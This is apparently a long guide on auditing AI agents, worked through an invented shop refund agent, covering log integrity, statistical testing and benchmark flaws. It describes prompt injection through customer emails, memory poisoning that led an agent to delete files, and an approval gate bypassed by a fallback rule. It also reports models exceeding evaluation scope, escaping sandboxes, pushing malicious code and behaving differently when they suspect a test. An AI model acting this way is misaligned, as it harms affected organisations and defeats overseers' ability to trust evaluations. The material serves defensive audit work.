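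An auditor can apply any of the three methods lightly or thoroughly. *NIST SP 800-171Ar3*, a sister guide by Ross and Pillitteri, sets the rigour of an assessment by its depth (how closely the assessor looks) and its coverage (how many objects the assessor examines). Reading one approval record line by line lacks coverage, while counting a month of approvals without opening any lacks depth.

### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

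Internal auditors evaluate both how well a control is designed and how well it operates in practice, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). A control has design effectiveness if it would work when operated as described, and operating effectiveness if it worked consistently over a period.

A control can be well designed without operating well, and vice versa. The shop's $100 threshold can operate perfectly for a year and still be poorly designed, because five refunds of $96 get past it. The approval screen may show every detail of a refund, but the finance employee may still approve 40 requests in two minutes on a busy Friday. Each approval is valid, but an auditor can infer from the times in the log that the employee probably did not read the requests.

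Auditors usually look at a control's design first, because sampling a year of records is of little use if the control could never have worked. The evidence for a design is a document, a walk through one case, or a single test. Evidence of operation has to come from the audit period, and the amount needed depends on whether program code, a person or a language model carries out the control. Ordinary program code treats the same input the same way each time, so one good test of the refund tool, plus proof that nobody changed its code or settings in October, covers most of the month. A person or a language model may handle the same input differently each time, so the auditor needs records from throughout the period.

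A control that nobody has triggered is hard to judge. If the refund tool refused nothing in October, nobody may have attempted a forbidden payment, or somebody may have switched the check off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses a check that stops agents from passing on more authority than they hold, and concludes that the check isn't running if its refusals fall to zero. That conclusion is too strong for an organization with one small agent, but the paper's remedy works for organizations of any size. It is to submit a request that the system should refuse, and see whether the system refuses it and records the attempt.

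### How far NIST's agent overlays have got

None of these methods is specific to AI agents. In August 2025, NIST began COSAiS, a project to adapt its controls to AI systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project's concept paper. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adjusted for one kind of system. NIST proposed five overlays, one each for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Digital Health Insights gives workplace copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and the refund agent would also be one.

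As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had no drafts of the two agent overlays. It had draft text for only one of the five overlays, an annotated outline on predictive AI from January. NIST renamed the project COSIS in the October update because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

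For now, auditors have to work out for themselves what agent-specific evidence general controls such as AC-5 require. They will probably still have to do some of this once the overlays are finished, because the overlays' stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That focus may not cover whether a customer deserved a refund, for example, which depends mostly on the shop's policy.

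### Ten items for the refund agent

The table below lists evidence for ten items, which the shop could derive from threats and workflow steps as described earlier. All figures are invented.

| Item | Evidence | Sample | Pass criterion | Looks sufficient but isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory and ownership.** A register lists the agent, its credentials and a named owner. | The register; lists of active credentials from the database and the payment provider; an interview with the owner | All credentials; the owner and the deputy | Every active credential is in the register, and the owner answers a test alert within one hour | A register entry that names a team mailbox or someone who has changed jobs |
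| **Permissions.** The agent can read orders and pay refunds, and can't change orders or pay anyone else. | Permission lists from both systems; forbidden actions tried with the agent's own credential on a test copy | Every permission; one attempt at each forbidden action | The lists match the approved ones, and both systems refuse every attempt | The list of tools in the agent's instructions |
| **Large refunds.** A person approved each refund above $100 before payment. | The provider's ledger; the approval service's log | All refunds above $100 in October | Each payment has its own approval for that order, amount and account, at most 30 minutes old | A screenshot of the $100 setting; approval notes in the agent's log |
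| **Untrusted text.** Instructions in a customer's email don't cause a refund. | Attack emails sent to a test copy of the live version; the refund calls that follow | An agreed set of attacks, each repeated | Forbidden refund calls stay below a rate fixed in advance | An instruction to ignore such text; the supplier's benchmark score |
| **Memory.** Every saved note has a source that supports it. | The notes, with a history of writes and deletions; the source emails and orders | 60 notes at random, and every note that mentions approval | Each note agrees with its source, and no note serves as an approval | A copy of the memory as it stands today |
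| **Versions.** The live agent used only models, tools and instructions that the shop had tested. | Version identifiers in the log; release approvals; the supplier's change notices | Every version that appears in October's log | Each version has a release approval dated before its first use | The model's product name, which may stay the same after an update |
| **Spending limit.** Refunds to one customer above $100 in seven days need approval. | The ledger, grouped by customer; a planted series of small refunds | All October refunds, and those of the six days before | No unapproved payment takes a seven-day total above $100 | A monthly total within budget |
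| **Logging.** The records are enough to reconstruct every refund. | The agent's log, the approval log and the ledger | All refunds for completeness; 25 from the ledger for detail | Every ledger entry has a log entry, and the auditor can explain all 25 from the records alone | A log that nobody has altered |
| **Shutdown.** Staff can stop all refunds within five minutes. | An unannounced drill, timed against the ledger | One drill by day and one at night | No refund leaves later than five minutes after the order to stop | A stop button that closes the agent but leaves queued payments to run |
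| **Incident response.** Staff contain a wrong refund and find its cause. | Incident records, alerts and logs; one planted incident | Every incident in six months | Each has an owner, a cause that the logs support, and a fix that somebody retested | A written plan; an empty incident register |

Many entries in the last column are offered as evidence that a control operates, but they only show how it was designed. Others are records that the agent produced about itself. An empty incident register could mean either that there were no incidents or that nobody noticed them.

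The pass criterion above for the ownership row includes a test alert because an agent can be in use without anyone knowing who would be alerted if it failed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes one such agent, which staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built for themselves. When it began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would detect a failure and who would receive the alert, and nobody could answer. A name in a register is easy to supply, but an answer to the test alert within the hour shows that the named person still responds.

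The source of a sample matters as much as its size. In the logging row, the auditor picks 25 refunds from the payment provider's ledger, because a sample picked from the agent's log could never include a refund missing from that log.

### One row worked through

The row on large refunds requires a reconciliation, an entry-by-entry comparison of two independent records. The auditor starts from the ledger, because a payment that nobody approved would not appear among the approvals.

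The comparison is only useful if the list of payments is complete. The provider sends the October ledger directly to the auditor so that nobody at the shop can edit it. The ledger covers every credential on the shop's account, in case the agent has access to one that the shop has forgotten. The auditor also checks that the total matches the refunds on the shop's bank statement.

That leaves 212 refunds above $100. For each, a script searches the approval service's log for an approval that meets the pass criterion. Approvals last 30 minutes, so the search starts at 11.30 p.m. on 30 September to include approvals for refunds paid just after midnight.

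| Result | Refunds | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Own approval, in time | 209 | Nothing further |
| Second payment on one approval | 1 | A connection timed out, and the agent paid $148 again |
| Approval too old | 1 | The agent paid $260 four days after the approval |
| No approval | 1 | The agent paid $480 to a card new to the shop |

The item fails. The original, looser criterion would have caught only the $480 payment.

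The auditor then also checks the approvals against the payments. Of the 217 approvals in the approval log, 210 led to a payment. The other seven should have expired, and the auditor presents one of them to a test copy of the refund tool to check that the tool refuses it.

A random sample of 25 of the 212 refunds would probably have missed the worst case, the $480 payment. The chance of including it would have been 25/212, or about 12%, and the chance of including at least one of the three exceptions would have been a little under one in three. Sampling saves effort when someone has to fetch and read each file, but a script can compare 212 entries as easily as 25. The auditor can use sampling for checks that require judgment. For example, the auditor might look at what the approval screen displayed, and how long the approver had it open, for 20 of the 209 clean refunds.

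The reconciliation shows that money left without an approval. It doesn't show why, and the shop can't repair the fault until it knows.

### What a log must hold

Darapaneni and colleagues list eight questions that an auditor must be able to answer about any action from the record alone: why the agent acted; which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used; who approved the action; and what changed as a result. Here are the answers for the $480 refund in the invented case.

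| Question | Record needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The request and the agent's stated reason | A customer reported a damaged chair; the agent wrote that finance had approved a refund |
| Which source? | The emails and order records in the model's input | The customer's email of 14 October |
| Which model? | The version identifier that the supplier returned | The version that the shop had tested |
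| Which memory? | The notes the agent read, with their origin | A note of 22 September: "finance pre-approves refunds for this customer" |
| Which permission? | The credential and the rule that let the payment through | A fallback rule: if the approval service doesn't respond within ten seconds, accept the agent's statement |
| Which tool? | The call, with every parameter | The refund tool, with $480 and the new card |
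| Who approved? | The approval service's entry | Nobody |
| What changed? | The ledger and any new notes | $480 left the shop's account |

The answers show that an engineer had written a fallback rule that defeated the approval gate whenever the approval service was slow, and that somebody had planted a false note in the agent's memory. The auditor would have found neither fault from the ledger and a list of tool calls alone.

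Some necessary fields are easy to leave out. If all the records from one run share an identifier, the auditor doesn't have to guess from timestamps which email led to which payment. Another useful field is the source of each parameter in a tool call, which *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its scheme. For the $480 refund, this field would show whether the card number came from the order database or from the customer's email.

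The shop also has to keep the log long enough for an investigation. Gomez and colleagues wrote a sample audit finding about a company whose incident logs kept too little of each conversation to investigate. The company had also deleted the important data under its normal retention rule before anyone looked. They suggest keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. That would be too short for the refund agent if a false note lay unused for four months. But the log is full of customers' emails, and privacy law may limit how long the shop can keep them.

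### Making later changes visible

A log is weak evidence if the person under investigation can edit it. Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different value. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second record that gives the same value. In a hash chain, the software computes each new value from the new record together with the previous value:

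*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)*

Suppose the October log has 9,000 records, and the false approval note is in record 5,000. If someone deletes the note, the record's hash no longer matches the stored one, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the break at record 5,000. Replacing the stored hash doesn't hide the deletion, because record 5,001's hash was computed from the old one, so every later hash would have to be replaced too.

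This protects the log only from someone who can't rewrite all of it. An engineer with full access could change record 5,000 and recompute the remaining hashes in seconds, leaving a valid chain. The shop therefore has to deposit the latest hash and the number of records so far somewhere the engineer can't reach, for example by sending both to the auditor every hour. A rewritten chain would then not match the deposited values. The count also exposes the simpler trick of deleting the last few hundred records, which leaves a shorter chain with no break in it. Records written since the last deposit remain unprotected, which with hourly deposits means up to an hour of records.

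### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A hash chain protects only the records that the software wrote. If the logging program crashes for ten minutes, the next record follows the last one from before the crash, and the chain is still valid. The chain also stays valid if an engineer takes the agent's payment credential and pays a refund from a laptop. That payment never passes through the agent, so the agent's log has no entry for it and no visible gap.

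An auditor needs a second, independent source to find a missing record. Darapaneni and colleagues propose comparing the log of the program that checks permissions with the log of tool calls. A tool call without a permission check has bypassed the control. However, if the same software writes both logs, one crash can remove an action from both. The payment provider's ledger is better for refunds because another company keeps it. The shop can check the agent's other actions against the mail server's list of sent messages and the database's own record of queries.

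Their target for the comparison, which they call illustrative, is that at least 98% of actions go through a permission check. Their simulated group of agents performs 120,000 actions a quarter, so the target would allow up to 2,400 unchecked actions in that time. That may be acceptable for database lookups, but the shop should accept no unchecked payments. A single percentage for all the agent's actions would hide this difference.

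### From a poisoned note to a payment

The $480 refund began with an email on 22 September that caused no visible harm at the time. An auditor who reads only October's records will see that the agent relied on its own memory. Li and colleagues propose a graph to connect events weeks apart. They call it Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the agent, such as the model, the tools and the long-term memory. Others represent temporary states, such as incoming text, the context given to the model, its reasoning, a decision or an action. Arrows between nodes represent relations such as "writes to", "reads from" and "invokes".

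An audit rule for this graph specifies where to start, what to trace backwards, what to trace forwards, and which conditions make the path a violation. For tool misuse, the auditor starts at a tool call, traces backwards to find the text that influenced it, and traces forwards to find its effect. The path is a violation if untrusted text influenced the call, the call had dangerous parameters, and its effect went beyond the original task.

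Li and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, a platform for running agents, with GPT-5 as the model. In one attack, they disguised a command that deletes the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook the rule for a user preference and saved it to long-term memory. It later retrieved the entry and passed the command to a tool that executed it, deleting the folder. The audit traced the memory write back to the attacker's message, and it traced the tool call, whose input contained the same command, back to the retrieved memory entry. Because that entry lies on both paths, the auditor can connect the deletion to the message that caused it.

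For the refund agent, the equivalent path runs from the September email to the saved note, then to the model's input on 14 October, and then to the refund call and the ledger. The shop can follow this path only if the log records both the write, with its source email, and the later read, with the note's identifier. If the shop has only the note's current text, it cannot trace the refund back to the email.

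Li and colleagues reproduced four composite attacks from earlier work and audited them with their own rules. The experiment shows that an auditor can recover a path across sessions when the software records every step, but it does not measure how often the method would miss an attack or flag an innocent action. The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the recording. To get enough detail, Li and colleagues had to add recording code at the points where OpenClaw assembles the model's input. They acknowledge that a platform with coarse logs would yield an incomplete graph.

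The graph can show that the false note was in the model's input when it requested the refund, but not that the note caused the request. The model might have requested the refund anyway because the customer was persuasive. The auditor can find out by rerunning the case several times with the note and several times without it, since the agent may behave differently from run to run.

### Two published evidence tables

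Gomez et al. and Darapaneni et al. have each published a table of the evidence that an AI audit or risk assessment needs. The Gomez et al. table is for companies that build the most advanced models, and it covers governance, data, development, testing and use. Its most useful feature is a column with an example test for each piece of evidence. For a company's safety framework, the test is to find documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a decision. In board minutes, the auditor looks for a launch that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. With saved copies of the model, the auditor checks cryptographically that the company deployed the version it had evaluated.

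The shop can't do much of this, because it has no copy of its supplier's model and no right to read the supplier's board minutes. The entries on systems in use apply better to the shop. One test is to investigate near misses, which are attacks that a control detected and blocked. The shop could investigate cases where its refund tool refused to follow hidden instructions.

The October 2026 template by Darapaneni and colleagues is specifically for agents. An organisation completes its 15 rows before deployment and again whenever the agent's authority changes, and every answer must be "evidence, not assertion". The row on budgets and emergency stops covers who holds the kill switch, which actions are reversible, and how to reverse them. The row on provenance covers whether each instruction keeps a label of its origin after the agent summarises it. The false note of 22 September illustrates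 this problem well, because a customer's claim entered the memory and came out as a statement about finance.

Several rows, however, accept documents that the organisation writes about itself, such as an architecture record or a memo on where to place human review. These documents are evidence of the system's design. Another row requires a figure for expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of failure by exposure, the agent's authority and how far the harm could spread. Darapaneni and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual models. An auditor could confirm that someone had done the calculation, but would have little basis for judging whether the result was right.

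| | Gomez and colleagues | Darapaneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Developers of advanced models | Organisations that run agents |
| Order | Phases of a model's life | Properties of the agent and its controls |
| Names the evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a test for each entry | Yes | No |
| Gives a sample and a pass criterion for each entry | No | No |

An auditor of the refund agent would do best to take the subjects from Darapaneni and colleagues and pair evidence with a test, as Gomez and colleagues do. The last row of the comparison is the larger problem. Two auditors could use the same table at the same shop and reach opposite verdicts because one read five approvals and the other read all 212. The book by Darapaneni and colleagues does give numbers elsewhere, such as a target of under an hour to answer the eight questions for a sampled action, but they measure the governance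 programme as a whole.

### "Not verifiable from outside"

For some items, the evidence exists but the auditor can't get it. The version row, for instance, depends partly on what the model's supplier runs. If the supplier changes a filter in front of the model but keeps the same version identifier, the shop's records won't show the change. An auditor who may answer only "met" or "not met" must then choose without enough evidence for either answer.

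*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (July 2026) tests whether an automated auditor can avoid this trap. The prototype is a custom version of ChatGPT instructed to separate confirmed findings from risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. Its developers, Levy and Berger, wrote six scenarios and fixed the expected finding for each before running it. In four, the evidence showed a definite fault: a missing source document, a missing output field, a tool error, and an agent without a valid owner. The prototype was supposed to declare these agents not ready. In the fifth, nobody could confirm that the agent's source material was up to date, so the prototype was supposed to answer "unknown" and ask the owner to test it. In the sixth, the auditor could not inspect the agent's private configuration, so it was supposed to answer "not externally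 verifiable" and list the evidence needed to settle the matter.

The prototype gave the expected kind of answer in all six scenarios. This is limited evidence that it works, because Levy and Berger wrote both the questions and the answers. They describe the result as a first check of feasibility. Every scenario contained a problem, so the test doesn't show whether the prototype would pass a healthy agent. The prototype also has a weakness that it checks for in other agents, because the hosting platform offers no complete export of its configuration. An outside auditor would therefore have to mark parts of the prototype "not externally verifiable".

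The last two scenarios are worth distinguishing in a manual audit. "Unknown" means that someone at the shop could find out the answer, while "not externally verifiable" means that the answer depends on access that the auditor lacks and the shop may lack too. SP 800-53A has a single result, "other than satisfied", for both a control with an apparent fault and one on which the assessor could not obtain enough information. The assessor has to explain in the report which case applies, and a reader who only counts results will miss the difference.

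A shop that expects to fail an item could abuse the "not verifiable" answer by withholding the log. To guard against this, the auditor can record who holds the missing evidence and whether they refused to provide it. If the shop has the log and won't hand it over, the item is not met, because the shop could have shown otherwise. If the supplier holds the evidence, the auditor can ask the supplier for a signed statement or narrow the item to what the shop can observe. For example, the auditor can verify the claim "the shop tested every version identifier that appears in October's log". This claim is weaker than "the model did not change in October", and the audit report should use the weaker wording.

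## How can a test settle an item when the agent varies from run to run?

The refund agent passes the checklist item on untrusted text if its rate of forbidden refund calls stays below a limit set in advance. The item uses a rate because the agent might ignore a malicious email in one run and follow an identical one in another.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this kind of variation in a cybersecurity evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation and affected real people and organisations. An agent that fails at that rate has a 79% chance of passing a single run and a 31% chance of passing five in a row.

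### What a clean set of trials permits

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find which failure rates a clean result makes implausible, the auditor sets that probability to a small value, conventionally 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

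*p ≈ 3/n*

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. An agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The approximation doesn't hold for a single trial. The exact formula then gives a bound of 95%, so one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 emails at random from the shop's October mail and runs each through a test copy of the refund agent, and the agent makes no wrong refunds in the test. The upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds is then 3/300, or 1%. The shop receives 10,000 emails a day, so the clean result is compatible with up to 100 wrong refunds a day. Even if the approval gate holds every refund above $100, the shop could lose up to $10,000 a day.

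The auditor could write: "In 300 trials on emails drawn at random from October's mail, this version of the agent made no wrong refunds. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on such mail is below 1%." The 95% is how often the method gives a true bound, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%. The auditor could not conclude from this result that "the agent does not make wrong refunds". To bring the bound down to one wrong refund a day, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials with no wrong refunds.

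A pass criterion can allow some failures if the test is longer. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The auditor has to choose one of these plans before starting. If the shop may repeat a failed 300-trial test until one has no failures, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The audit report should therefore list every attempt.

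### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the cases the agent will meet. Attackers break that assumption because they choose their emails. If one in 100 versions of the lamp email works, an attacker who sends 100 different versions has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then keep using the version that worked. The average success rate of the auditor's attacks doesn't limit how often the best attack can succeed. For hostile email, the auditor should report which attacks they tried, how much effort they put into improving them, and whether any succeeded.

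The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten attack emails, each sent 30 times. If the outcome depends only on chance within the model, there are 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. If it depends only on the wording of the email, the repeats add nothing, so the auditor has only ten trials and the bound is 26%. The right bound is probably somewhere between, but the auditor can't tell where from a result with no failures. Adding different emails is usually more useful than adding repeats, although some repeats are needed to reveal variation on the same input.

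Even a test without attackers can have the wrong mix of cases. Suppose long threads with several orders make up 30% of live mail but only 20 of the 300 test emails. Twenty clean trials give an upper bound of 14% on the error rate for these threads, or up to about 420 wrong refunds a day if 3,000 of them arrive daily. The overall figure of 1% doesn't show this. Random sampling from recent live mail gets the mix right on average, and the auditor can add extra trials for types of email that are rare but expensive to get wrong.

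### 2,310 attacks on a research assistant

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accounts for some of this variation. The researchers, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested an NVIDIA assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. They defined 22 threat scenarios, such as making the assistant put a phishing link in its report. They prepared 21 attacks for each scenario and ran each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored the assistant's output at three stages, from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a full success.

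To test attacks hidden in outside material, the researchers inserted the hostile text directly into the search results. Otherwise, an attack could have failed only because the search never found the poisoned document. The scores measure how the assistant handles an attack that has reached it, so they don't estimate how often an attack on the web would succeed.

The average score for these attacks fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, as later rewriting removed some of the planted text. Attacks typed in by the user didn't weaken, with averages of 0.42 and 0.44. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with a very low average. An auditor needs the average score to describe the whole set of attacks and the maximum to show what one good attack can do.

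Ghosh and colleagues then added an instruction not to include links or text unrelated to the topic in a few scenarios where the assistant had proved vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario. A similar instruction to the refund agent might reduce wrong payments, but the shop would still need the approval gate.

The study also shows that scoring can introduce errors. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged most of the scenarios. On 99 final reports that people also scored, its score was identical to theirs 76.8% of the time, lower 14.1% of the time and higher 9.1% of the time. Missed failures weaken a clean result. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, 300 trials with none recorded give a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. The refund agent's auditor can avoid most of this problem by counting calls to the refund tool,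 which needs no judge.

Each scenario had 105 runs, but most of the attacks were variants of a few that people had written. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow if they were calculated as though every run was independent. The assistant also follows fixed steps and has only read-only search tools, so the study includes no misuse of tools. The study is a good model for organising a test, but it provides little evidence about agents that make payments.

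### When the test itself is faulty

A benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) can give wrong results for every agent it tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in scoring, so a positive result didn't reliably mean the agent had completed the task. Seven had faults in the tasks, so an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

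One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, has customer-service tasks much like the refund agent's. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. The researchers also used their checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

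A refund agent whose email tool has crashed would also pass every test of the form "the agent does not pay the thief". In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) call this result "safe by incompetence" and record it separately from cases in which an agent recognises an attack and refuses. The distinction is useful to an auditor, though their model rankings are weak evidence because they tested five models on only nine tasks and used one of the five to judge the results.

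Two additions to the refund agent's test would catch this fault. The auditor can include genuine claims that the agent should pay, to confirm that it is working, and can run the attacks against a copy with its defences switched off. If no attack succeeds on the copy either, the attacks are too weak or the test is broken, and a clean result on the real agent is no evidence that it is safe.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend clearing all leftover data between tasks. This matters for the refund agent because it keeps notes. If a false note from trial 12 is still in its memory during trial 13, the trials are not independent, and the auditor can't tell which email caused a wrong payment.

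A badly isolated test can cause real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Before sending the first attack email, the refund agent's auditor should confirm that the test copy can't reach the live payment account.

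### Scoring safety apart from the finished task

Many benchmarks record whether the agent reached the right final result. A refund agent could pay the correct $40 after opening six other customers' orders, and a test that checked only the payment would count this as a success. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit-Bench to detect such failures. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, enforces permissions and passes messages. The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, e-commerce and healthcare. The requests are harmless, but each task also contains records or tools that the agent isn't allowed to use or doesn't need.

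The scoring rules stay hidden from the agent, and the benchmark gathers evidence from logs that the agent can't alter. The safety score covers three kinds of violation: using the wrong tool, opening the wrong record, and passing information to someone who shouldn't have it. Other scores cover task completion, the validity of the agent's individual actions, and stability under disturbances such as hidden instructions and tool errors. Liu and colleagues combine them as follows:

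*overall = safety × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)*

Because the safety score multiplies all the others, an agent can't make up for violations by finishing more tasks. Here are the results for three of the ten configurations.

| Model and harness | Safety | Completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
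| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The configuration that completed the most tasks, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, had a much lower safety score than Gemini. The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table gives Gemini 0.41, and the formula also produces 0.41. These models date from early 2026 and have successors, so the ranking is out of date. Distinguishing between finishing a task and finishing it safely is likely to remain useful.

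Most configurations did worst on access to records. Agents tended to choose a reasonable tool and then use it on the wrong object. This suggests testing whether the refund agent looks up only the orders that belong to the person writing to it, since permission to use the order database doesn't guarantee that it will. Among the disturbances, hidden instructions lowered stability the most, with scores between 0.17 and 0.24 in all ten configurations.

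An auditor should use the separate scores from this design without multiplying them. An agent that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for everything else gets the same overall score, 0.4, as an agent with those scores reversed, and the shop would want to know which one it has.

### Starting from the agent's code

Random trials are a poor way to find a fault that appears only under rare conditions. For example, the fallback rule that let the $480 refund through applied only when the approval service was slow. If the service never slowed down during the test, no number of trials would reveal the fault, but an engineer could find it in minutes by reading the refund tool's code.

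*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of search. The system reads an agent's code and settings and draws a graph of its components, their connections, suspected weaknesses and existing defences. It then looks for paths by which an outsider's text could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For each path, a language model writes an attack and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. The system runs the conversation and checks whether the violation occurs.

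AgentLens found 70 candidate paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five widely used coding agents, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One, in the coding agent Aider, lets instructions in a project's README file pass from the model that plans a change to the model that edits the code.

Running the attack is an important step. On Langflow, another agent application, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while a tool that only reads code found none that Lv and colleagues could confirm. That tool's false alarms included dummy passwords in test files.

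A confirmed attack can also show that an item is not met, however rarely the agent fails. If the item is "the refund tool pays nothing above $100 until it receives an approval", one reproducible violation is enough. Finding no violation doesn't show that the item is met, because a test can miss flaws. When Lv and colleagues tried AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, it found 15, missed five and raised no false alarms. Nobody knows what share of undiscovered flaws it would miss.

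The method requires access to the agent's code, which the shop can give for its own tools but not for the supplier's model. For the refund agent, the auditor could read the code to find paths and test whether each one works, then use random trials to estimate how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes.

### When evidence expires

Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to the model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is finished. In their experiment, adding one instruction halved the average risk score in the scenarios they retested.

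A new model can also change the result. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes (isolated test environments) in controlled tests. An auditor who applied an older model's result to Mythos 5.2 could therefore have overstated the risk. The next update could instead increase the risk, and the old result would then understate it.

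The software around a model also affects how safely it behaves. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for safety in OpenClaw and 0.34 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, where it took many more actions. A product's name may not reveal such differences. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An auditor therefore can't rely on a test of one to settle an item for the other.

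Not all evidence expires at once. For the refund agent, the auditor could use these rules.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All trials of the agent's behaviour | Direct tests of the refund tool's code |
| Someone edits the instructions | Trials of any behaviour the edit could affect, usually all of them | Direct tests of the refund tool's code |
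| An engineer adds or changes a tool | Tests of that tool, and attack trials, because there may be new paths to harm | Direct tests of unchanged tools |
| The agent gains a permission | Permission tests, and attack trials, because a successful attack can now do more | Direct tests of unchanged tools |

The October reconciliation of payments and approvals remains true of October after any of these changes.

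Evidence can also become outdated while the agent stays the same, because customers change what they write and attackers learn new methods. A fixed schedule, such as the quarterly retesting under AIUC-1, limits how long such changes can go unnoticed. A known change still calls for its own retest. If the supplier updates the model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could otherwise run untested for three months.

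### When the agent suspects a test

All these calculations assume the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully, in which case the auditor measures only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's measure of this for Mythos 5.2, which used tools that examine the model's internal workings. Suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

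That gap makes improvements hard to interpret, including Mythos 5.2's lower tendency to escape from sandboxes. In a similar case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

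A model's statements about its situation don't settle the matter either. In one of the incidents involving the accidental internet connection, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic judged its actions consistent with knowing that the internet was real. When researchers altered the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. So an auditor can't assume that a model that mentions being tested would behave differently outside a test, or that a model that doesn't mention it suspects nothing. Closer monitoring may not make up for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites the institute's pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

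In the worst case, suspecting a test would always prevent the refund agent from failing. If the agent suspected a test in 270 of 300 clean trials (an invented figure), only the other 30 would provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to almost 10%. The real effect of suspicion is probably weaker, but the auditor has no measured value to use instead.

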